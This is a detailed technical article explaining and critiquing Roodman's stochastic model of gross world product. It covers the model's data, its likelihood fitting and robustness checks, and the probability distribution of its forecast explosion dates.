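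In the last interval in the data, from 2010 to 2019, GWP starts at 53,704 billion dollars, which gives an X of 0.00245 and a λ of about 86. Then m averages about 62, and X in 2019 has a mean of 0.00180 and a standard deviation of 0.00035. The mean corresponds to a GWP of about 94 trillion dollars, and one standard deviation on either side corresponds to 68 trillion and 139 trillion. The range extends 45 trillion above the central value but only 26 trillion below it, because a nearly symmetrical spread in X becomes lopsided when converted back into output. A regression with a simple added error leaves out this fat upper tail. The actual figure for 2019, 73.6 trillion, was in the lower part of the range.

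The same formula covers a gap of any length between observations in a single calculation. For most other equations with noise, a researcher would have to approximate these probabilities, often by simulating many paths across each gap, and repeat this for every set of parameter values considered.

The link to the Feller process also shows that the equation for Y has exactly one solution. The standard proofs don't apply, because they assume a limit on how steeply the equation's terms can rise with Y, and the reinvestment term gets steeper without limit as output grows. But the Feller process has a unique solution, and Roodman carries this result over to Y through the change of variable.

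### Relatives in finance

Roodman credits ideas for the model to John Cox, a finance theorist who built on the work of Black, Scholes and Merton. Several standard price models are special cases of the GWP equation.

If B = 0, expected growth and volatility are both constant, and the equation becomes geometric Brownian motion:

dY = (s + δ)·Y·dt + σ·Y·dW

This is the usual starting point for modelling share prices, and the Black-Scholes formula for options assumes it. The change of variable does not work here, since Y^0 is always 1, but the model approaches this case as B approaches zero.

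If s = 0, the equation becomes the constant elasticity of variance model, which Cox proposed in 1975. Expected growth is constant at δ, but volatility still depends on the level of Y. Cox restricted B to values below zero, which makes a share less volatile as its price rises. Cox was also the first to extend a Feller-type process by raising it to a power. Roodman's model does the same, but adds the reinvestment term and allows B to be positive. Without the reinvestment term, expected growth does not accelerate, so Roodman uses the Cox model as the exponential alternative in his statistical tests.

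Financial economists use the Feller process to model interest rates and call it the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. In their version b is negative and c is positive, so the rate tends to return to a positive average. The noise also shrinks as the rate approaches zero, which helps keep the rate from becoming negative. In the preferred fit for GWP, b is positive and c is negative. The drift then pushes X away from the value at which the drift is zero. If X is below that value, the drift carries it down to zero, where GWP explodes.

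### One exponent for both trend and noise

The solution depends on volatility rising with exactly half the exponent of expected growth. If volatility were proportional to Y^κ, the noise in X would be proportional to X^(1−κ/B) and Itô's correction to X^(1−2κ/B). The Feller process requires noise proportional to the square root of X and a constant correction, which only κ = B/2 gives. The table compares this choice with two simple alternatives, all with B = 0.552.

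| Volatility of growth | Increase in volatility, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Noise in X | Itô's correction in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | proportional to X | proportional to X |
| Proportional to Y^(B/2), as in Roodman's model | 19-fold | proportional to √X | constant |
| Proportional to Y^B | 375-fold | constant | proportional to 1/X |

The last row resembles a model of stock market bubbles by the physicists Sornette and Andersen, in *A Nonlinear Super-Exponential Rational Model of Speculative Financial Bubbles*. They assume that rising prices attract more buyers, so that the growth rate of a price P rises with P^(m−1). Their m − 1 corresponds to B, and volatility rises in the same proportion as growth. To make the equation solvable, they add a term to the drift that cancels Itô's correction. 1/P^(m−1) is then a random walk with a constant drift, and the price becomes infinite when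 the walk first reaches zero.

Unlike the noise in the Feller process, the noise in this random walk does not fade near zero, so the walk could become negative, where the price has no meaning. Sornette and Andersen avoid this by adding crashes as a second source of randomness. Faster price growth compensates investors for a greater risk of a crash, so the chance of a crash rises with the growth rate, and a crash always comes before the price reaches infinity. The GWP model has no such crashes. *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009) presents a later model in the same tradition, in which the date of the singularity is itself random.

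Sornette and Andersen use their change of variable to test the model. If the model is correct, applying the change to actual prices should produce an ordinary random walk with normally distributed steps. The transformation raised the confidence level in a test for normality from 11% to 96% for Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before its crash in early 1994, and from 73% to 86% for the Nasdaq before April 2000. They chose five parameters to make the transformed data look as normal as possible, so some improvement was to be expected. Their best fits correspond to a B of 0.4 for Hong Kong and 0.5 for the Nasdaq. Both are close to the 0.552 for world output, although neither theory explains why they should be.

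Economic theory gives no obvious reason to prefer the middle row of the table, and Roodman acknowledges that the restriction may distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been. It could also affect the estimate of B, because B determines both how growth accelerates and how the scatter around the trend changes as the economy grows. If actual volatility has risen less than 19-fold since 10,000 BCE, the fitted model must have ancient shocks that are too small, modern shocks that are too large, or a lower B than the acceleration alone would suggest. A separate exponent for the noise would remove this conflict, but the exact formula would no longer apply.

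## The data and the fitting method

The preferred fit uses 36 values of GWP, each calculated by multiplying population by income per person. Roodman takes population from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) up to 1400, from the economic historian Angus Maddison for 1500 to 2010, and from the United Nations after that. Income per person for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500 to 2010 also comes from Maddison, with later revisions for Western Europe. Growth rates from the International Monetary Fund extend the income figures to 2019. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes an income of 400 dollars per person a year, Maddison's estimate of subsistence.

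### Filling in early incomes

That leaves 18 dates, half of the series, with an estimate of population but none of income. Roodman fills them in by assuming that between two dates with known incomes, the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. If y₁ and P₁ are income and population at the earlier known date, then

ln y = ln y₁ + e·ln(P/P₁)

where e is whatever number makes the line reach the next known income. The values of e below follow from Roodman's figures.

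| Span | Income per person | Population (millions) | Change in income per 1% more people (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 400 to 467 | 4 to 168 | +0.04% |
| 1 CE to 1000 | 467 to 453 | 168 to 265 | −0.07% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 453 to 625 | 265 to 438 | +0.64% |

The relationship between population and income changes sign twice, depending only on whether income rose or fell between the known dates. Within each span, GWP varies as population raised to a power close to 1, or to 1.64 after the year 1000, so most of the early series is population data converted into GWP.

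The rule goes wrong around the Black Death. World population falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, so the rule lowers income per person from 551 to 541 dollars. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, and Roodman's own series for France rises from 1,469 to 1,853 dollars over the same century (in 2011 prices). If world income per person had risen by 3%, GWP would not have fallen. Roodman acknowledges that the method may understate such short-term Malthusian effects.

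In 1998, the economist J. Bradford De Long instead estimated early incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied this relationship back to one million BCE. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when incomes were escaping the Malthusian balance, and may not hold for the millennia when that balance prevailed. The method also predicted poorly, since it has income per person rising from $404 to $494 between 1 CE and 1000, while Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

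De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by a factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this factor out because goods also improved before 1800, and there is no way to say by how much.

### How good the population figures are

Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls McEvedy and Jones's pre-1500 figures for most countries "little more than guesses". Errors for individual countries may partly cancel in a world total, but not if they are all in the same direction. Even the world totals are visibly rounded. Roodman's table has 190 million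 people in 200, 400 and 500 CE, which the fit treats as two intervals of exactly zero growth.

The disagreement is far larger than 30% for 5000 BCE. HYDE, a database of past population and land use built for environmental research, puts world population at that date at 19 million, against 5 million in Roodman's table. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017), which describes how HYDE was built, gives a range of 5 to 20 million in the earlier literature. In Roodman's table, population grows about 16 times as fast in the five millennia after 5000 BCE as in the five before. With HYDE's figures, it grows only 1.7 times as fast. The choice of source for this one date therefore determines whether the early data show a strong or a mild acceleration.

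Roodman does not use HYDE's population series, on the grounds that it mostly interpolates between older estimates, including those of McEvedy and Jones. Fitting the model to interpolated values would treat them as new observations.

The figures for dates before 10,000 BCE are even less reliable. Roodman follows Kremer in using three population estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960, the earliest of which is 125,000 people in one million BCE. A later estimate by Kenneth Weiss, of half a million people, seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the area and population density it starts from multiply to 9.65 million. Roodman's preferred fit leaves out all dates before 10,000 BCE, both because the data are poor and because he doubts that one set of parameters can describe humanity before and after the evolution of language.

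### Weights for uncertain data

What Roodman does take from HYDE is its range of uncertainty, h. As Roodman quotes it, h is 1% from 2000 onwards, 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE, with straight lines in between. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give 95% for the earliest date, which makes almost no difference. They based the ranges partly on the literature and partly on their own judgement, and they attach no probabilities to them. Each observation then gets the weight

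w = 1/(1 + 2h²)

The weight is 1/3 for h = 100%, 0.47 for 1 CE, 0.89 for 1700 and almost exactly 1 today. By this formula, the 20 observations from 5000 BCE to 1400 count as much as 11.5 fully weighted ones, and the 15 since 1500 count as much as 14.5.

Roodman offers a rough justification. Suppose output followed a plain random walk, and its true change over some interval had variance V. If the values at both ends contain independent errors of size h·Y, the measured change has variance V + 2h²Y². The errors therefore weaken the evidence from a squared change of a given size by a factor of 1/(1 + 2h²Y²/V). Setting V equal to Y² gives the formula.

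That last step favours the old data, because it assumes that random shocks over one interval are about as large as the whole economy. In the preferred fit, shocks between 900 and 1000 CE have a standard deviation of only about 17% of output. Using this figure and an h of 46% in the full expression gives a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.71 from Roodman's formula. The 0.06 is too low, since neighbouring estimates come from the same source and probably share much of their error, which cancels out when the growth rate is calculated. Still, there is no particular reason to think that 0.71 is right. The ranges also leave out errors in income, since they cover only population.

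### From observations to parameters

The method of fitting is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded history most probable. It works as follows.

1. Pick trial values for the four parameters s, B, δ and σ.
2. Take two neighbouring observations. Using the exact formula for the distribution at a later date, compute the probability density of the second value, given the first and the number of years between them.
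3. Take the logarithm of this density and multiply it by the observation's weight.
4. Do the same for every pair and add up the results.
5. Adjust the parameters and repeat, until no change makes the sum any larger.

In symbols, the quantity to maximize is

L = Σ wᵢ·ln p(Yᵢ | Yᵢ₋₁, tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)

The 36 values make 35 pairs, since the value for 10,000 BCE has no predecessor and serves only as a starting point. Without the weights, L would be the logarithm of the probability density of the entire series. In the model, each value depends on the past only through the value before it, so this density is a product with one factor per pair, and its logarithm is a sum.

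Two of the pairs show that parameter values that fit one part of the data better can fit another part worse. The table compares predictions from the preferred estimates with predictions made by halving s and keeping the other parameters the same. The predictions are approximate central values calculated from the published estimates.

| Interval | GWP at the end | Prediction, preferred s | Prediction, half of s | Effect of halving s on the density |
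|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 to 1700 | 397 | about 500 | about 410 | up by about 60% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1,128 | about 970 | about 830 | down by about half |

A lower s fits the seventeenth century better, while a higher one fits the nineteenth better. Halving s lowers the weighted sum for these two pairs by about 0.3. The search balances such trade-offs across all 35 pairs by adjusting all four parameters together.

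Since the density leaves out paths that explode before the next observation, parameters under which the economy would probably have exploded by now have a low likelihood. Roodman also fits a version with a reflecting boundary, which sends paths back from infinity instead of stopping them there as an absorbing boundary does, and reports whichever version fits better. For GWP, the absorbing boundary fits better.

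The search runs over the Feller process's parameters (the logarithm of a, along with b and ν) and the exponent −1/B. Roodman then converts the results into s, B, δ and σ, and converts their standard errors using the delta method, a standard approximation. Roodman's *Modeling Human Trajectory*, a public archive of code and data on the droodman GitHub page, contains the program that produces the estimates and a spreadsheet that shows how the GWP series was put together. The program requires version 16 or later of the statistics package Stata, and an add-on that Roodman describes as being "in a primitive state".

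### Why one observation a decade

If the model is right, uneven spacing needs no adjustment, because the density takes the length of each gap as an input. The annual data since 1950 also would not outweigh the ancient figures simply because they are more numerous. In a random walk with constant drift, for example, the best estimate of the drift is the total change divided by the total time. Extra readings in between do not change that estimate and only help to measure the volatility.

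Annual figures are available from 1950, and using them all would increase the sample from 35 observations to 97. Roodman prefers to keep one per decade, plus 2019, because the model assumes that only the current level of output matters for future growth, which is doubtful over short periods. GWP fell by 0.7% in 2009 and then grew by 5.8% in 2010. An economist would call this a recession and a recovery. In the model, a fall in output slightly reduces expected growth, so the rebound is due to chance.

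If output keeps returning to a trend in this way, growth tends to be slow after years of unusually high output and fast after years of unusually low output. When a model without such a trend is fitted to the data, growth therefore appears to slow as output rises. The annual data cover only the period when the economy was very large, so a lower B can fit them, because it reduces growth more at high output than at low output. The problem is much smaller when the data are a decade apart, because a deviation of a few percent matters little when output grows by 46%, as it did from 2000 to 2010.

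The estimate of B falls from 0.552 to 0.429 when annual data are included. Roodman attributes this to the return to trend, but the smoothness of recent growth may also contribute. Annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%, and B also determines how volatility rises with output. Including the annual data cuts the model's volatility for 2019 from 10.1% to 4.6% a year, while the figure for 10,000 BCE hardly changes, from 0.52% to 0.46%. The lower B produces this pattern. To the extent that smooth growth explains the lower estimate, dropping the annual data hides a fault in the noise term more than it corrects a bias.

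### A test on simulated histories

Roodman tested how well the method recovers B from so few observations by applying it to simulated GWP paths, all generated from the preferred estimates with a true B of 0.552. Each path starts at 1.6 billion dollars and advances in steps of a tenth of a year until GWP reaches 100 trillion dollars or 25,000 years have passed. Roodman took 36 readings from each path, with the same relative spacing as the real data. If a path took about half as long as actual history, for instance, its last readings came five years apart instead of ten. Roodman then estimated B from each set of readings using both maximum likelihood and a least-squares regression like Kremer's.

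| | Maximum likelihood | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that gave an answer | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Average error in B (bias) | −0.0008 | +0.019 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates of B | 0.05 | 0.136 |

The two methods differ mainly in the spread of their estimates, with least squares having about seven times the variance of maximum likelihood. Least squares is also biased, but its estimates typically miss by far more than the bias of 0.019, in either direction. The maximum likelihood estimates have a spread of 0.05, which matches the standard error of 0.049 that Roodman reports for B in the real data, so the formula for the standard error seems to work even with 35 observations.

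The paper is inconsistent about the number of paths. The main text gives 10,000, but a footnote describes generating 1,222 and keeping 1,000, after discarding those that ended lower than they started. The larger number fits the reported results better. Roodman gives a p-value of 0.13 for the bias of −0.0008, which is about right for 10,000 paths, but with 1,000 it would be around 0.6. Also, under the preferred estimates, fewer than one path in a billion never explodes, so it is hard to see how 222 out of 1,222 could have ended lower than they started. The footnote may describe an earlier run with different parameters.

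As Roodman says, maximum likelihood was bound to do well here because the data came from the model it assumes. The comparison measures how much precision is lost by using least squares when the diffusion model is true. It cannot show that the actual economy follows the diffusion. To measure how far off the estimate of B would be if it does not, one would have to simulate histories from another process, such as one whose volatility rises more slowly with output, and fit Roodman's model to them. The simulated readings were also exact, with no guessed populations or interpolated incomes, so the spread of 0.05 excludes any error from the historical data.

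## What the fits found

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. They start in either one million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 they include either every annual figure or only one per decade. The last column of the table gives expected growth at the 2019 level of output, derived from the published estimates.

| First observation | Data after 1950 | B | Standard error of B | Median explosion year | Expected growth in 2019 |
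|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.518 | 0.028 | 2060 | 4.9% |
| 1 million BCE | One per decade | 0.630 | 0.041 | 2041 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.429 | 0.042 | 2073 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred fit) | One per decade | 0.552 | 0.049 | 2047 | 7.1% |

B is at least ten standard errors above zero in every fit. The choice of modern data affects the results more than the choice of starting date. Keeping only one observation per decade raises B by 0.11 or 0.12 and brings the median explosion year forward by 19 or 26 years. Dropping the three observations before 10,000 BCE lowers B by 0.08 or 0.09 and delays the median by 6 or 13 years. The highest and lowest estimates of B differ by 0.20, about four times the standard error in the preferred fit, which doesn't account for uncertainty about which data to use.

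The explosion year depends on expected growth as well as on B. For the preferred fit, the formula without noise puts the explosion about 25 years after 2019. All four fits start from a 2019 growth rate well above the actual 2.9%, so even the latest of the four median explosion years rests on the assumption that growth in 2019 was unusually slow.

Roodman only mildly prefers the last fit, which leaves out the annual data and the period before language, when a better way of making handaxes may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants. Both fits with annual data fail both of Roodman's tests on the residuals, while those with one observation per decade fail only one. But the choice of fit changes the forecast a lot. Someone who treats the smooth growth since 1950 as evidence about the long run, rather than a distortion, would use the annual data and get a forecast of 2073.

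### What the other parameters mean

The parameter s, which Roodman calls an investment rate, is the expected growth rate, before depreciation, of an economy with an output of one billion dollars, not the share of output that society saves. In the preferred fit it is 0.0147% a year. If Roodman had measured GWP in trillions, the same fit would have had an s of 0.67%. The parameter combines how much people invest with how much the investment achieves, so its low value could mean that people living near subsistence put little into acquiring knowledge or that their efforts produced little. A single series for output cannot separate the two explanations.

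The standard error of s is 40% of the estimate, but this overstates the uncertainty about growth because errors in s and B tend to offset each other. The fit with the highest B has the lowest s (0.000073), and the fit with the lowest B has the highest s (0.000362).

The estimated depreciation rate is extremely low. With a δ of −0.0000337, an economy that reinvested nothing would take about 20,600 years to lose half its output. By comparison, machines that lose 3% of their value a year, as in Roodman's four-input example, lose half in 23 years. Roodman considers such a low rate implausible for physical or human capital, but thinks it could make sense if ideas are what matters in the long run. The estimate also varies 37-fold across the four fits, and is more than two standard errors from zero only in the million-year fit with annual data.

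The noise parameter σ is the volatility of annual growth when output is one billion dollars, and it is 0.46% in the preferred fit. Its effect is easier to compare across fits over one doubling time. In the preferred fit, the shocks accumulated over that time have a standard deviation of 0.31 in the logarithm of output. Because growth since 1950 has been so smooth, including every year of it lowers the standard deviation by more than 40%, from 0.31 to 0.18 in the preferred fit and from 0.40 to 0.22 in the million-year fits.

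Roodman's approximate formula converts the four values of B into values of φ between −0.31 and 0.47, which he takes to suggest roughly constant returns to research. The estimates are not precise enough to show whether returns rise or fall, but all four are far above the −3 from recent US data.

### The test against exponential growth

To test whether growth accelerates, Roodman refitted the other parameters with s fixed at zero and doubled the resulting loss in log-likelihood. If s were zero, this likelihood-ratio statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. It is 61.7 in the preferred fit and between 39.5 and 62.9 in the other three.

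A value of 61.7 means that the data are about 25 trillion times as probable under the best accelerating model as under the best restricted one. The ratio is approximate because each ancient observation has a weight of less than one, but no plausible adjustment would make the restricted model competitive.

That model is Cox's constant elasticity of variance model, in which expected growth is δ at every level of output, from the first farmers to the twenty-first century. To match average growth over the whole series, δ would have to be about 0.09% a year, a rate at which output doubles every 780 years. The actual doubling between 2000 and 2019 would then be extremely unlikely. The rejection is overwhelming but not very informative, because hardly anyone believes in a single growth rate for 12,000 years.

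Roodman's test does not compare the diffusion with more serious rivals, which allow the growth rate to change without tying it to the level of output. The researcher Ben Garfinkel lists several in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a review of the evidence. One is a series of three exponential periods, each with its own growth rate. In another, growth slows within each period until a breakthrough speeds it up again. In a third, which Garfinkel finds the most likely of these, growth within each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, adds a single gradual step up in growth around the industrial revolution, with no acceleration before or after. In another candidate, growth accelerated until the late nineteenth century, when rising output stopped producing more people, and then settled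 down.

Roodman's own series gives a reason to test models with step changes. GWP rose 42-fold between 4000 BCE and 1000 CE, which with a B of 0.552 should have raised the expected growth rate about eightfold. But output grew by an average of 0.07% a year from 4000 to 3000 BCE and by only 0.04% from 1 to 1000 CE. The series shows little sign that the economy grew faster as it got larger over these five millennia. The figures are too uncertain to be decisive, but they fit a step change at least as naturally as a steady acceleration.

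In a comment on Garfinkel's review, Roodman replies that most such comparisons lack a defined standard of fit. Any curve can match any history if the error term can absorb whatever the curve misses. Testing a curve requires stating how the errors behave, for instance that each is independent of the last, and checking whether they do. Only then can one say that the data are more probable under one model than another. This is a good reason to value the diffusion model, but it isn't evidence against rival models that nobody has yet put in the same form. Roodman accepts that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

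Roodman and Garfinkel also differ over which value of B matters. Garfinkel's review mostly tests whether growth was proportional to output, which means a B of 1, as Kremer found for population. Roodman points out that any B above zero leads to infinity, and he estimates B at only about 0.55. Both can be right, because that estimate is nine standard errors below 1, which counts against proportional growth, but a weaker scale effect passes the only test Roodman gave it.

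Regional histories could in principle provide separate evidence. Roodman considered fitting the model to continents before 1500, when they had less contact, but Eurasia dominates the world total and the American series is too short and uncertain. Kremer made a simpler comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another after the last ice age. As Davidson reports it, the regions ranked in the same order by technological level in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE, a match that would occur by chance one time in 120. This supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but it does not establish a constant value of B. Davidson also notes that some regions started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

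### Changing the historical data

To check whether errors in the ancient figures could explain the result, Roodman shifted them all in the same direction. The size of the shift depends on h, the HYDE range of uncertainty used for the weights. Multiplying every GWP value by e^(−h) reduces output in 10,000 BCE by 63% and output in 1 CE by 53%, but leaves the latest figures almost unchanged. Multiplying by e^h raises the same two values by factors of 2.7 and 2.1.

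| Change to the series | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| None (preferred fit) | 0.552 | 2047 |
| Ancient output lower | 0.492 | 2050 |
| Ancient output higher | 0.616 | 2043 |

Lower ancient output reduces B because the rise in the growth rate is then spread over a larger rise in output. The explosion date barely changes because it depends mostly on growth at the current level of output, which the modern data determine.

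This check covers only errors that the ancient figures share. HYDE's population for 5000 BCE is nearly four times the one Roodman uses, while the upward shift multiplies output at that date by 2.4. The shift also multiplies the neighbouring values by 2.7 and 2.3, so the pattern of growth between these dates hardly changes. Correcting a single date could change that pattern much more, but Roodman reports no such test.

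As a second check, Roodman replaced the whole series with De Long's. De Long's figures end in 2000, so Roodman also stopped the preferred series there for comparison. The switch lowers B from 0.595 to 0.517 but moves the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022. The explosion can come earlier despite a weaker scale effect if expected growth at the end of the data is higher. Under the formula without noise, these dates correspond to expected growth in 2000 of roughly 5% a year with Roodman's series and 9% with De Long's.

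The forecast is also sensitive to recent data. When Roodman's series ends in 2000, the median explosion year is 2031. Adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 moves it to 2047, a delay several times as large as the effect of changing all the ancient figures. Half the paths in the De Long fit would have exploded by 2022.

### Starting a million years ago

Strangely, the million-year fit with annual data implies a 97.8% chance that an economy starting at the earliest level of output, $50 million a year, never explodes. In the model, an economy that never explodes dwindles towards nothing. Roodman simulated 99 paths from this starting point, and only one escaped decline.

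This is because the economy starts below the unstable equilibrium, so it shrinks without positive shocks. The level of this equilibrium relative to the first observation differs greatly across the four fits.

| Fit | GWP at the start (billion dollars) | Balance point (billion dollars) | Chance of never exploding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE, annual | 0.05 | 0.077 | 97.8% |
| 1 million BCE, one per decade | 0.05 | 0.045 | 61.1% |
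| 10,000 BCE, annual | 1.6 | 1.16 | 14.6% |
| 10,000 BCE, one per decade | 1.6 | 0.069 | 1 in 6 billion |

The 61.1% and 14.6% have standard errors of more than 50 percentage points, so they contain almost no information. The 97.8% is more precise, with a standard error of 7 points, but it depends on Deevey's guess that 125,000 people were alive in one million BCE. If the population had been 500,000, with the same income and fitted parameters, the chance of never exploding under Roodman's formula would be about 0.1%.

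Taken at face value, the fit implies that the human lineage was very lucky to survive. Roodman offers two readings. The first relies on the anthropic principle, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1974. Under this principle, whatever we observe must be compatible with our being there to observe it. If most possible histories end in extinction, only the few that do not will have people in them to study economic growth. We should therefore not be surprised that takeoff occurred in our history, however unlikely it was at the start.

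On the second reading, the model is badly incomplete, and Roodman says it surely is. With output as its only variable, it cannot represent a population's Malthusian recovery after a setback, so it is less stable than real populations probably were. It also uses the same parameters before and after the development of language.

The second reading is more convincing. Survivorship could be used to defend any model that makes our existence improbable, so it gives no reason to believe this one. It also does not explain why the one simulated path that escaped decline exploded within a quarter of a million years, while the actual economy stayed tiny for far longer. A single path is weak evidence, but Roodman observes that all the simulated paths diverge from the historical record. The forecast from today's output is still just as extreme, because an economy of 74 trillion dollars is so far above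 the balance point that explosion is practically certain under the same fit.

### Population and income per person

Roodman also fitted the model to world population, GWP per person and French GDP per person. France stands in for the world's most productive economies because it was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has unusually good records. From 1280 onwards, the French figures draw on wages and prices in sources such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral. All the series start in 10,000 BCE and have one observation per decade after 1950. The table's growth rates for 2019 follow from Roodman's estimates and data.

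| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year from 2019 (standard error) | Expected growth in 2019 | Actual growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| World population | 0.558 (0.068) | 2175 (48) | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| GWP per person | 1.699 (0.335) | 2028 (5) | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| French GDP per person | 0.945 (0.262) | 2065 (43) | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The scale effect for population is almost the same as for GWP, as expected, since most of the early GWP series is population data. The population estimate is about half of what Kremer found with a regression. The median explosion year is more than a century later for population than for GWP, which Roodman attributes to the worldwide fall in fertility. Roodman also writes that the noise parameter is larger for population than for GWP, to accommodate this surprise, but in his table it is smaller. The noise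 over one doubling time is also smaller, at 0.25 for population and 0.31 for GWP.

The close match between expected and actual population growth in 2019 is misleading. In 1968, when population was growing by 2.1% a year, the fitted equation gives an expected rate of only 0.8%. Since then the expected rate has risen with population while the actual rate has fallen, and the two were crossing in 2019. In the model, the expected rate keeps rising, but the United Nations expects population growth to keep slowing.

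An equation that predicts population growth from population alone leaves out the economy that supports people. This omission mattered less while extra output soon led to more people, but Davidson thinks that link ended in the richer countries around 1880. Roodman chose GWP as the main series because output is a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate than population is.

Income per person suits the model even less. A society can reinvest part of its output in machines, schools or research, but it cannot reinvest a ratio of output to population. If population depends on output, income per person results from at least two interacting processes. The usual practice of dividing everything by population works in models where population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, but Roodman's theory rejects that assumption.

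World income per person stayed between 400 and 551 dollars from 10,000 BCE to 1400 and then rose to 9,663 dollars by 2019. Reproducing so sudden a rise requires a B of 1.7, which means that the growth rate more than triples each time income doubles. When Roodman ran this fit forward from 10,000 BCE, half of the paths had exploded by 6822 BCE. For the French fit, half had exploded by 6674 BCE. Maximum likelihood allows such a fit because it compares each observation only with the one before. A model can therefore fit the change from each observation to the next tolerably well and still make the whole sequence very unlikely.

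Exponential growth is also harder to reject for France. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 41.6 for population and 44.0 for GWP per person, but only 5.8 for French GDP per person. The French series has just 21 observations, and two of those are the assumed world incomes for 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

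## The probability distribution of explosion dates

The explosion date varies across paths of the fitted diffusion, so the model gives a distribution of dates, with a median of 2047. A path explodes when the transformed variable X = Y^(−B) reaches zero. Roodman publishes the median date, its standard error and the chance of never exploding. The other dates and probabilities in this section are calculated from the published estimates of the preferred fit, unless credited to a source.

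### What can happen at zero

In the Feller process for X, the noise and the b·X term both vanish at X = 0, leaving only the constant c to move the path. If c is negative, nothing can lift the path off zero. If c is positive, it pushes the path back up, and a large enough c keeps the path from reaching zero at all. The table also gives each case in terms of ν = c/a − 1.

| Constant drift c | ν | Behaviour at X = 0 |
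|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Below −1 | The path stops there for good |
| Between 0 and a | Between −1 and 0 | The path may stop, bounce off, or do something in between |
| Above a | Above 0 | The path never reaches zero |

X = 0 represents infinite output, so with a reflecting boundary, output would reach infinity and immediately become finite again. Roodman suggests interpreting this to mean that the probability of output being infinite at any given moment is zero. With an absorbing boundary, that probability grows as more paths explode. If B were negative, X = 0 would instead represent zero output, and the type of boundary would determine whether a collapse was permanent or followed by recovery.

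In Roodman's fits, the absorbing boundary does better than the reflecting one for all four versions of the GWP series. In the preferred fit, c is about −22.8 times a, and for values like this the reflecting-boundary formula gives infinite densities near zero, some of them negative. Making c positive with the same s and B would require shocks about three times as large, which would raise the model's volatility of annual growth in 2019 from an already high 10% to around 30%. Growth has been too steady, relative to its upward trend, to support shocks of that size.

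When c lies between 0 and a, the boundary can be "sticky", a behaviour first revealed by Feller's work on diffusions in the 1950s. *A modified Euler-Maruyama method to simulate a one-dimensional sticky diffusion* (2026) explains that a sticky diffusion slows down so much at the boundary that it spends a positive amount of time there. Each visit lasts only an instant, but the path returns so often that the visits add up. At an elastic boundary, the path also has a fixed chance of ending per unit of time spent there. Roodman and the mathematician Goran Peskir worked out the sticky solutions for the Feller process in a separate paper, *Sticky Feller Diffusions*.

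For world output, a sticky boundary would mean an economy that is infinite for some of the time and finite again afterwards. The data give no reason to consider this. Sticky and elastic boundaries require a ν between −1 and 0, while the preferred fit has −23.8 and even the closest of the other three has −12.3. (The main text of Roodman's paper gives the relevant range as 0 to 1, apparently by a slip, but the estimates are far outside that range too.)

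### From a gamma variable to a date

With an absorbing boundary, the exact solution for X also gives the share of paths that have not yet exploded after t years. It is the sum of the first factors in the density of X:

P(no explosion by t) = Σ g(λ; m + 1 − ν), where λ = X₀/(a·τ)

As before, g is the gamma density and τ is elapsed time with a small adjustment for depreciation. Repeated integration by parts reduces the sum to a single probability. If G is a gamma variable with shape −ν, then

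P(no explosion by t) = P(G < X₀/(a·τ))

The threshold on the right falls as time passes, so fewer and fewer values of G lie below it. Each value of G therefore corresponds to one explosion time, the moment when the threshold has fallen to exactly G. At that moment τ = X₀/(a·G). Converting τ back into ordinary years gives the explosion time T:

T = −ln(1 − b·X₀/(a·G))/b

When b is close to zero, this simplifies to

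T ≈ X₀/(a·G)

Starting from 2019, the two versions give medians that differ by about three days, so the short one is good enough.

G has a shape parameter of 23.78, so its mean is 23.78 and its standard deviation is 4.9, about a fifth of the mean. Larger values of G correspond to earlier explosions.

For 2019, GWP is 73,640 billion dollars, so

X₀ = 73,640^(−0.552) ≈ 0.00206

a = e^(−12.66) ≈ 0.00000318

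X₀/a ≈ 648 years

The median of G is 23.45, so the median wait is 648/23.45 = 27.6 years. This puts the median explosion year at 2047, which matches the published figure. Other percentiles of G give the rest of the distribution.

| Share of paths that have exploded | Value of G | Years after 2019 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.3 | 20.0 | 2039 |
| 25% | 26.9 | 24.1 | 2043 |
| 50% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 2047 |
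| 75% | 20.3 | 31.9 | 2051 |
| 95% | 16.4 | 39.6 | 2059 |
| 99% | 13.9 | 46.5 | 2066 |

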